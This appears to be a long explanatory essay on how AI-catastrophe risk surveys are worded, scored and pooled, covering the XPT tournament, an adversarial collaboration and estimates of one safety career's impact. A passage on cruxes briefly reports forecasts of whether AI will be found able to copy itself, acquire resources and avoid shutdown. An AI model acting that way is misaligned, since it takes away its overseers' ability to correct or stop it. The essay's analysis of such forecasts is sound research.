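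None of the questions matches Scher's wording, though. The extinction questions all count permanent disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive, so the chance that AI "kills us all" must be lower than the probability respondents gave. The questions also don't tell respondents to assume that people keep building AI. A researcher who expects governments to ban the most dangerous systems will have allowed for that, and might well give a higher figure for a world without a ban. Scher's two changes would move the answer in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

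Questions about dates were much more sensitive to wording. Grace's team asked some respondents for the probability that high-level machine intelligence would exist by certain years, and asked the others for the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. Both questions are about the same probability curve, but the chance reached 50% after 34 years for respondents given fixed years and after 17 for those given fixed probabilities.

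Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" moved the forecast date from 2047 to 2116. The gap persisted in the fourth round, when the dates were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it. Respondents who got the occupations question had first considered when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons and two other kinds of worker, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, despite an instruction to consider only whether automation would be feasible.

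### Where the threshold lies

The size of the disaster in the question can affect the answer more than anything else in it. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI-related global catastrophe by then, defined as at least about 800 million deaths, the median was 1% or 5%, depending on the speed of AI progress.

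The two questions also concern different kinds of event. An event can pass the lower threshold without killing anybody if it is expensive enough. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would cause such an event, forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. They named deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. A failure that shut down a country's payment systems could make the 62% forecast correct but would be very weak evidence about extinction.

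A practical advantage of the lower threshold is that the institute could check these forecasts within the panelists' working lives. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035.

Readers can't infer the threshold of harm from the word "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. LEAP's threshold for deaths is about 800 times as high.

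### Percentages and odds

The largest measured effect comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes it in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The institute recruited several hundred people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and asked them about the dangers covered in the tournament. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger wondered at first whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

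The institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked the questions again, with answers given as odds. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

We can't conclude that people really think the probability is 1 in 30 million. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me", and would have given a different number for each list. Their original 2% may have been just as loose.

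The Forecasting Research Institute had also made two changes at once, giving people a list of examples and switching from percentages to odds. Commenters on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which mattered more. One thought odds alone would account for most of the effect, since people see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another suspected the examples, and proposed showing one group very unlikely events in percentages and another group fairly likely events in odds. The examples would be responsible if the first group gave the lower answers, and the odds format if the second did.

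Research on risk perception gives the first commenter some support. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", although the two are equal. Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" may therefore need to give a smaller probability when using odds than when using percentages.

Percentages are also awkward for very small probabilities. One in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion all fall between 0% and 1%, so writing them takes a string of decimals. A person who believes the chance is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%. If she rounds up to 1%, she overstates her belief by a factor of 10,000. For a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, that raises the expected number of deaths from 8,000 to 80 million. Rounding 40.4% to 40% lowers the estimate by only about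 a hundredth.

When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. One employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in those groups, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues make a similar argument about their respondents, and add that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. But the effect in the public survey was so large that a much weaker one would still matter. For example, a 1,000-fold drop would cut the tournament experts' 3% chance of AI-caused extinction to 0.003%.

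The spread of answers gives some reason to doubt that AI researchers' headline figure is an artefact of this kind. The writer Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25% in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* If everyone in the bottom quarter had really meant one in a million, the median would still be 10%, and the mean would fall by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The median would fall only if many people who wrote 10% or more had meant something far smaller, and people can easily express a probability of 10% as a percentage.

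Some people use numbers as high as 15% to mean "unlikely". Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she was optimistic about whether AI would cause extinction, then put the chance at about 15%. A survey that recorded only the 15% would classify her as worried.

Offering answers in bands causes a similar problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at a public event at Harvard, where the organisers adapted the AI Impacts question and offered seven bands. The analysts counted the lowest band, "under 5%", as 2.5%, so someone who thought the chance was one in a billion counted the same in the average as someone who thought it was 4%. Five of the seven bands lay above 20%, which may have led newcomers to think that answers in that range were normal. The organisers also told people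 to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely without outside interference. Because the organisers changed the format and the condition together, the survey can't show how much each change contributed to the high answers.

### Open questions and leading ones

A researcher can ask people what worries them instead of giving them a risk to rate. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London did this in the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. An open question like this can't suggest extinction to anyone. In AI Impacts' survey, 46% of respondents were seriously concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Part of the gap surely comes from the format, since AI Impacts' respondents could rate every scenario on a list highly, while O'Donovan's could name only one main concern.

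The 3% figure is good evidence that extinction is not the top worry of most AI researchers, but it doesn't show how probable the other 97% think extinction is.

Grace has criticised the London survey's methods. Its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for her 2023 survey, outsiders can't check how its researchers chose whom to contact, and they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace runs a competing survey, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the low response rate is a real weakness. Still, only an enormous bias could make a majority view appear to be held by just 3%.

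Scientific American reported the opposite complaint, that AI Impacts leads its respondents towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the point of view of people worried about existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

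Grace replied that it matters whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She later added, in answers about the survey's methods, that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. She conceded that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but thought their main value was in disproving the claim that nobody working in AI is worried.

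The survey's results count against parts of the criticism. The question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence includes the assumption that Dietterich disliked, but it had the lowest mean of the four. Van Erven wanted a mechanism, and the question that comes closest to naming one, about the loss of human control, had the highest. Both critics also complained that respondents were guessing, and Dietterich doubted that most of them had carefully analyzed the risk. This complaint is harder to answer because more careful wording would not fix the problem.

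### A vote share mistaken for a probability

Even a clear question can lead to a false result if the people who asked it misdescribe the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report on LEAP stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the panelists had been predicting vote shares, not giving the probability of each outcome. The institute had described three scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each one as the closest match to reality. It asked about a vote because a vote gives a definite result, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether progress had been "rapid".

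A candidate's expected share of the vote differs from her chance of winning. A pollster may expect her to get 55% of the votes and be 90% sure that she will win. Similarly, one LEAP expert might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while another might think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, though the first gives the scenario no chance of a majority. If an expert's answer of 23% is the average share she expects, her probability that at least half the panel chooses the rapid scenario could be anywhere from zero to 46%.

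In November 2025 a reader pointed out that the report had omitted the wording about the closest match, and then that its figures did not seem to be probabilities. The institute corrected both errors. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

The mistake would be easy to repeat with catastrophe forecasts. The 28% and the 23% are the wrong numbers to use when combining LEAP's separate risks for the slow and rapid worlds, even though they look like the right ones.

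### Rewards for honest answers

People who forecast elections or inflation can be paid according to their accuracy. For this to encourage honesty, the organisers need a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose Ben thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If he says 20%, his expected score is:

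0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

If Ben says 40%, his expected score rises to 0.20, and if he says 5%, it rises to 0.1825. Any misstatement worsens his expected score by the square of the difference between what he says and what he believes. Without the squaring, the rule would no longer reward honesty. Ben would expect a score of 0.32 for honestly saying 20% and only 0.20 for saying 0%, so he would do best to say 0%.

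The Brier score gives forecasters almost no reason to get the order of magnitude of a very small probability right. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is one in a million but writes 1% makes her expected score worse by only 0.0001.

The rule fails completely for extinction, because forecasters can receive a score only if humanity survives. The outcome is then 0, and the score is the square of the probability they gave. Lower scores are better, so forecasters who care about their score do best by saying 0%, whatever they believe.

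A bet on extinction has the same defect, since the winner could never spend the prize. The person betting on extinction could instead take $100 now and promise to repay a larger sum in 2100 if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, she would break even by promising $125 if she put the chance of extinction at 20% (0.8 × $125 = $100), or about $102 if she put it at 2%. But over 74 years, a small disagreement about interest rates would matter far more than that $23 difference, and both parties would probably die before the repayment was due.

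The tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's answers, because they could check those predictions as soon as the tournament ended. The hope is that the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the right answer. But if a well-known estimate has influenced the group, a participant can do just as well by copying that estimate. Karger remembers an expert who based forecasts on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. A participant who agreed with the superforecaster, but expected most experts to follow Ord, would still earn more by predicting that the experts' answer would be close to Ord's estimate.

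The participants who predicted others best gave much lower risks themselves. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

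Participants with low estimates may have predicted the others' answers better without understanding anybody's argument. The median estimates for extinction from any cause were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. If all the participants had assumed that everyone else agreed with them, someone who believed 0.1% would have missed these medians by 0.9 and 5.9 percentage points, while someone who believed 50% would have missed them by 49 and 44. The participants who were most worried about AI did overestimate how worried the others were, as one would expect if they were judging others by themselves.

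## Combining estimates that disagree

Even when forecasters answer a well-worded question honestly, someone still has to combine their answers into one number. The method hardly matters if the answers are close together, but when they are as spread out as they are for AI catastrophe, two respectable methods can give results that differ by a factor of four or more.

### Three ways to pool

Suppose five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer once they are in order, which here is 5%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number:

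mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 86.1% / 5 = 17.2%

The third method uses odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. For the geometric mean of odds, one multiplies everybody's odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

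pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The five people's odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0000002, and its fifth root is 0.0457, which converts to a pooled probability of 4.4%.

Odds are used because the geometric mean of plain probabilities gives inconsistent answers. In an example from *Aggregating forecasts*, Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and Bob thinks 99%. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, which pool to a 95.2% chance of rain and therefore a 4.8% chance of no rain. The geometric mean of the probabilities would be 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which don't add up to 100%.

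The three methods react very differently to one extremely low answer. In this table the person who said 0.1% says something lower, and everyone else's answer stays the same:

| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer is one in a billion | Lowest answer is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

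With the geometric mean, a single answer of zero makes the combined estimate zero, whatever everyone else answers, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. A group with one of each has no geometric mean. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament, the XPT, gave exactly zero for extinction caused by AI, so anyone pooling those forecasts geometrically would have to drop the zeros or replace them with some small number, and the choice of number would affect the result.

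The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 10% and 1%. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The gap grows quickly as the lower estimate shrinks. If one engineer puts the chance that a bridge will collapse today at 10% and another puts it at one in a billion, the geometric mean is about 1 in 95,000. Drivers shouldn't accept that figure, as most would, because the chance that the second engineer has made a mistake is far greater than one in a billion.

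The geometric mean does better when an extreme answer comes from better information. If a journalist puts the chance that a minister will resign this week at 10%, and the minister's secretary puts it at 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean is 1.0%. If the secretary instead says 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean falls to 0.3%, while the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, even though the secretary knows more. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds also had the best Brier score of the three methods, at 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). But those differences are small, and the test covered only answers between 1% and 99%.

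Members of the public who put the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million or less seem to have meant only "extremely unlikely", but the geometric mean would treat their answers as precise estimates. The median is a reasonable protection against jokes, typing errors and misreadings. Its drawback is that, if the median is below 60%, someone who answered 60% could change their answer to 99% without affecting the result.

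### Six forecasters on AI

Seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Six of them answered for AI, giving 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published a pooled figure of 9.7%, which is the geometric mean of their odds. (The group labeled it with "probabilities", but the geometric mean of the probabilities is 8.7%.) The median of the six answers is 13% and the arithmetic mean is 17.3%. Without the 1% answer, the pooled figure would have been 14.8%, so that answer lowered it by about a third.

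Some of the spread comes from different definitions of catastrophe, which no pooling method can fix. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths in that case and a 20% chance otherwise, for an overall chance of 40% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). That estimate includes wars fought with AI, but another forecaster wasn't sure whether wars caused by AI should count.

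A third reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%, and suggested polling themselves and taking the geometric mean, which would be about 2%. If the two figures come from two lines of argument and only one can be sound, the arithmetic mean of about 10% would be a better summary.

The choice of method matters even more for alien invasion. The three answers were 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%, and their pooled estimate was 0.00014%. Their arithmetic mean is more than 200 times as high.

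### Separate evidence and shared evidence

Forecasters sometimes push a pooled estimate further away from 50%, which is called extremizing. They usually do this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, often between 1.5 and 2.5. With a power of 1.5, the 4.4% from the five answers above falls to about 1%.

Moving a pooled estimate further from 50% can be justified if people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two detectives both start by thinking a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each then finds a different clue that is four times as likely if the suspect is innocent, so each puts the chance of guilt at 20%. Any average of their estimates is also 20%. But someone who had seen both clues would give odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%, which is what squaring the detectives' pooled odds of 1 to 4 gives. If both detectives had found the same clue, 20% would be correct,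 and squaring the odds would count that clue twice.

Extremizing away from 50% also assumes that everyone started from 50%. Suppose the detectives had both started at 1%, because the suspect was one of a hundred people in the building, and each had found a different clue that raised the figure to 5%. Together the clues would justify about 22%. Squaring the odds gives 0.3%, which is nearly 80 times too low and lowers the estimate when the clues should raise it. People disagree deeply about the starting probability of human extinction, so extremizing a pooled p(doom) is hard to defend.

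Shared sources also reduce how much a large group adds. If everyone has read the same essays, their errors will tend to agree, and averaging won't cancel them out. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. A group of n people is then worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the effective number of independent forecasts is 4.8. Recruiting another thousand people would barely help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and that limit is 5 here. Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of extinction, because that would require knowing the errors, but it is unlikely to be small among people who read the same websites and go to the same conferences.

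### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree because they have seen different evidence, sharing it should bring their estimates closer together. This did not happen with the experts and superforecasters in the XPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little.

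The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single topic. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The team recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project.

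The sceptics first read a set of essays making the case for AI risk. Over the eight weeks, participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and allotted about an hour to each of the most promising ones. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

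During the project, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had shifted some probability to an AI takeover that would not count as an existential catastrophe, because the project's definition covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

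Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, because each side could list the other's best arguments in terms the other would mostly recognise. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case omitted its first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

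That argument may be the centre of the dispute. The sceptics reasoned that many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died, while the concerned participants reasoned that several things would have to go right for people to survive. With four steps at 50% each, the first approach gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives about a 6% chance of survival. Both calculations are valid, but the sceptics took survival as the default and the concerned participants took extinction. Each side appealed to a different kind of history. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future usually fail. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

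The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. But for the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points. This is partly because someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later believing it is 1% or more, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

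Some of the forecasts behind these results changed when participants spent longer on them. One question was how likely people would think a catastrophe was if AI systems had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group treated this as one of the most alarming things that could happen. When they spent an hour on it, the median participant expected to be less worried if it happened, and individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe in that case ranged from 6% to 90%.

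The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both expected AI to surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Both also saw a substantial chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. They disagreed about timing, with the concerned group giving a 35% chance of such an outcome before 2100 and the sceptics 7.6%. The median date by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

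### Whether to pool at all

The sceptics' final median of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% differ by a factor of more than 160. The arithmetic mean of the two medians is 10%, higher than any sceptic's final forecast. The geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, lower than any concerned participant's, so neither average represents both groups. The average over all 22 people also depends on the organisers' decision to recruit equal numbers from each group. They could have raised it from about 12% to 16% by inviting twice as many concerned people with the same views.

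For most purposes it is better to report both numbers and check whether the decision depends on which is right, because often it won't. One of the sceptics thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If a precaution is worth taking at 0.12%, people can adopt it without first settling the disagreement.

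When the decision does depend on the number, the arithmetic mean is more suitable than the geometric one, because the groups are relying on assumptions that can't both be right. The weights should then be the reader's own probabilities that each group is right:

pooled probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%

Here w is the chance that the concerned group is right. Someone who sets w at only one in ten still gets a combined estimate of 2.1%, about 17 times the sceptics' figure. Changing the sceptics' 0.12% to one in a million would lower this only to 2.0%. The result depends almost entirely on w, so the next step is to look for evidence about which group to trust.

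### A check on short-range forecasts

Some evidence of this kind arrived in 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute had known outcomes for 38 of the XPT's short-range questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The median forecast improved on a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is a good argument for pooling forecasts on ordinary questions.

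The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI. The four AI outcomes were high scores on three tests of language models and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given these outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

The four outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the scores rose together as language models improved. Any single ratio between the two groups' probabilities favours the experts by only between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent. The experts may also just expect faster change in general. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50,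 but it cost $7.50.

Underestimating AI progress counts somewhat against the sceptics' view that powerful systems will take a long time to arrive. It is much weaker evidence about whether such systems would kill people. Across all the resolved questions, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risk, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either side's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

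### Whom to defer to, and what to report

The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration differed over whose change of mind would influence them. Among the questions put to the sceptics, whether superforecasters had become more worried by 2030 would change their views most. The concerned group would learn a lot if alignment researchers became much less worried, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from it. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared.

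Trusting other people's opinions is often sensible, but pooling all-things-considered credences, which already include those opinions, counts some people more than once. Pooling independent impressions avoids this. Suppose Carla has studied AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%. Four colleagues would each say 2% on their own reasoning, but they respect Carla and move halfway towards her, to 21%. The five independent impressions average 9.6%, but the all-things-considered credences average 24.8%, because Carla's opinion gets three-fifths of the weight instead of one-fifth. A newcomer who sees the higher average will probably take it as the result of five separate judgements. If the newcomer moves towards it and then answers the next survey, Carla's opinion is counted again.

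Each of the five should still act on their all-things-considered credence, since ignoring what Carla knows would be foolish. But they should give their independent impression to anyone who will combine it with other people's. If a question asks only for "your probability", respondents have to guess which of the two to give.

The case for deferring to experts is that they know how the systems work, predicted AI progress more accurately, and have spent years on a problem that the sceptics studied for 80 hours. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range geopolitical questions, which may be poor preparation for judging a technology with no close precedent. However, several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-range questions, so the two groups differ less than this argument suggests.

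One reason to favor superforecasters' estimates is that worry about AI leads people into safety research but doesn't make anyone a superforecaster. Another is distrust of long arguments. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group argues in several steps because it predicts a break with the past, which precedent can't support. A second reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that when one fails to move intelligent people with good records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The same reader thought safety researchers had more at stake, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster could go from 0.1% to 2% without losing much.

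Neither case is strong enough to justify ignoring the other group. A newcomer would do well to write down an independent impression before looking at anyone's numbers, and then to choose a weight for each camp as a whole, since weighting every expert equally would favor the larger camp. Weights between a quarter and three-quarters for the concerned group give a probability between 5% and 15% under that group's narrow definition of catastrophe. A newcomer who settles on 40% gets 8%, and an honest answer to a survey would mention that most of that 8% comes from other people's estimates.

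## The chance that one AI safety career averts catastrophe

A newcomer who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 8% still doesn't know how much she could lower it by working on the problem. Nobody can observe this effect, so people who quantify it usually estimate how much the whole field lowers the risk, then calculate what one more person would add. Some survey evidence supports the first step, but the second relies on models with no track record to check them against.

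### How far specialists think the field lowers the risk

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett came closest to asking specialists about this directly. They sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance in August 2020, received 75 replies, and published results in 2021. One question was how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI is, at any time. Another was how likely it would be if AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, and nothing else important changed. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and "rationality" here means the community around the LessWrong forum.)

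| Probability of existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| As things stood | 23% | 10% |
| With no further work from these communities | 32% | 25% |
| Difference | 9 points | 15 points |

The 9-point difference is more useful because, if the same people answered both questions, it is the average gap between each person's two answers.

Nine percentage points is 90,000 microdooms. If 10,000 people eventually did this work, each would remove 9 microdooms on average. But the question assumed that everyone outside those three communities kept working, so the 9 points don't cover the whole field. Many respondents also worked at organisations with close ties to the communities, so they were partly estimating the value of their own and their colleagues' work. And they answered more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people worked on AI safety.

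A second survey from the period, Bensinger's (2021) *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, concerned how much more research could achieve. Bensinger put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research. For comparison, respondents could imagine 10,000 top researchers working together for 200 years before human-level AI arrives. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.

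Taken literally, the median response implies that two million researcher-years would remove 20 percentage points of risk, or 200,000 microdooms. That is 0.1 microdooms per researcher-year, or 4 over a forty-year career. If the most valuable research comes first, someone starting now would reduce risk by more than this average.

Bensinger's second question was about AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended, whatever the reason. The median answer rose to 30% and the mean to about 40%. One respondent, who answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explained that technical research was necessary but many other things also had to go right. Another answered 15% and 30%, assuming that the researchers would hand a blueprint to someone else, who might ignore it. This person's first answer would have been about 30% if the researchers built the system themselves.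 If these respondents are right, much of what a safety career achieves depends on whether AI companies use the results.

The sample was small. Bensinger also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its high estimates, and this may have affected who replied and what they said. Even so, the answers were lower than Bensinger had expected. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer more than 10% to a question close to the first one. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) who did technical or strategic research at those organisations gave an answer above 10%.

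More recently, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and if they instead make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. For AI misalignment, it fell from about 17% to 9%.

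These experts evidently think ordinary precautions could remove nearly half of some risks within five years. But dividing the 8 or 10 points among today's safety workers would be a mistake. The study counts $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe, so most of the risk is far from existential. The second scenario also includes laws and company policies, and the experts gave AI developers and governments the main responsibility for reducing the risks. The organisers described each scenario in a single sentence to avoid anchoring answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different measures.

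### What one more worker adds

A simple model, which its author calls extremely naive, goes from the field's total to one person's share. It assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 20 percentage points. It also assumes logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of the workforce lowers the probability by the same amount:

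total reduction = 0.2 × ln(n) / ln(100,000)

Here n is the number of workers and ln is the natural logarithm. A doubling is worth about 1.2 points, whether the field grows from 350 to 700 or from 50,000 to 100,000. To find what the next worker adds, subtract the total for n workers from the total for n + 1. Once the field has more than a few dozen people, the result is very close to:

effect of one more worker = 17,400 microdooms / n

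| Workers already in the field | Total reduction | Next worker adds | Average per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 50 microdooms | 291 microdooms |
| 1,100 | 12.2 points | 16 microdooms | 111 microdooms |
| 2,000 | 13.2 points | 9 microdooms | 66 microdooms |
| 10,000 | 16.0 points | 1.7 microdooms | 16 microdooms |

With 350 people in the field, the average effect per person is nearly six times the marginal effect, which is what the 351st person would add. The two differ because of diminishing returns. The first few people could choose from a whole unexplored subject, and their contributions raise the average, but a newcomer can't make those contributions again.

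The risk would rise by about 50 microdooms if any one of the 350 left, and by about 102,000 if they all left together. The second figure is more than 350 times 50, which is 17,500, because losing one person matters less when the others stay.

Someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal figure, because the other 350 people will do their work whether or not she joins. The average is useful for other decisions, such as whether a funder should have paid for the field. In this model, recruiters who divide the field's achievements by its headcount and offer the result as a reason to join would overstate a newcomer's effect about sixfold when the field has 350 workers and nearly eightfold when it has 2,000.

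The distinction disappears if returns don't diminish. In a linear version of the model, growth from 350 workers to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, so each new worker averts about 10 microdooms regardless of when they join.

### How many people already do this work

In the logarithmic model, doubling the number of workers halves the effect of adding one more, so an outdated headcount can badly distort the estimate. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) uses a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 400.

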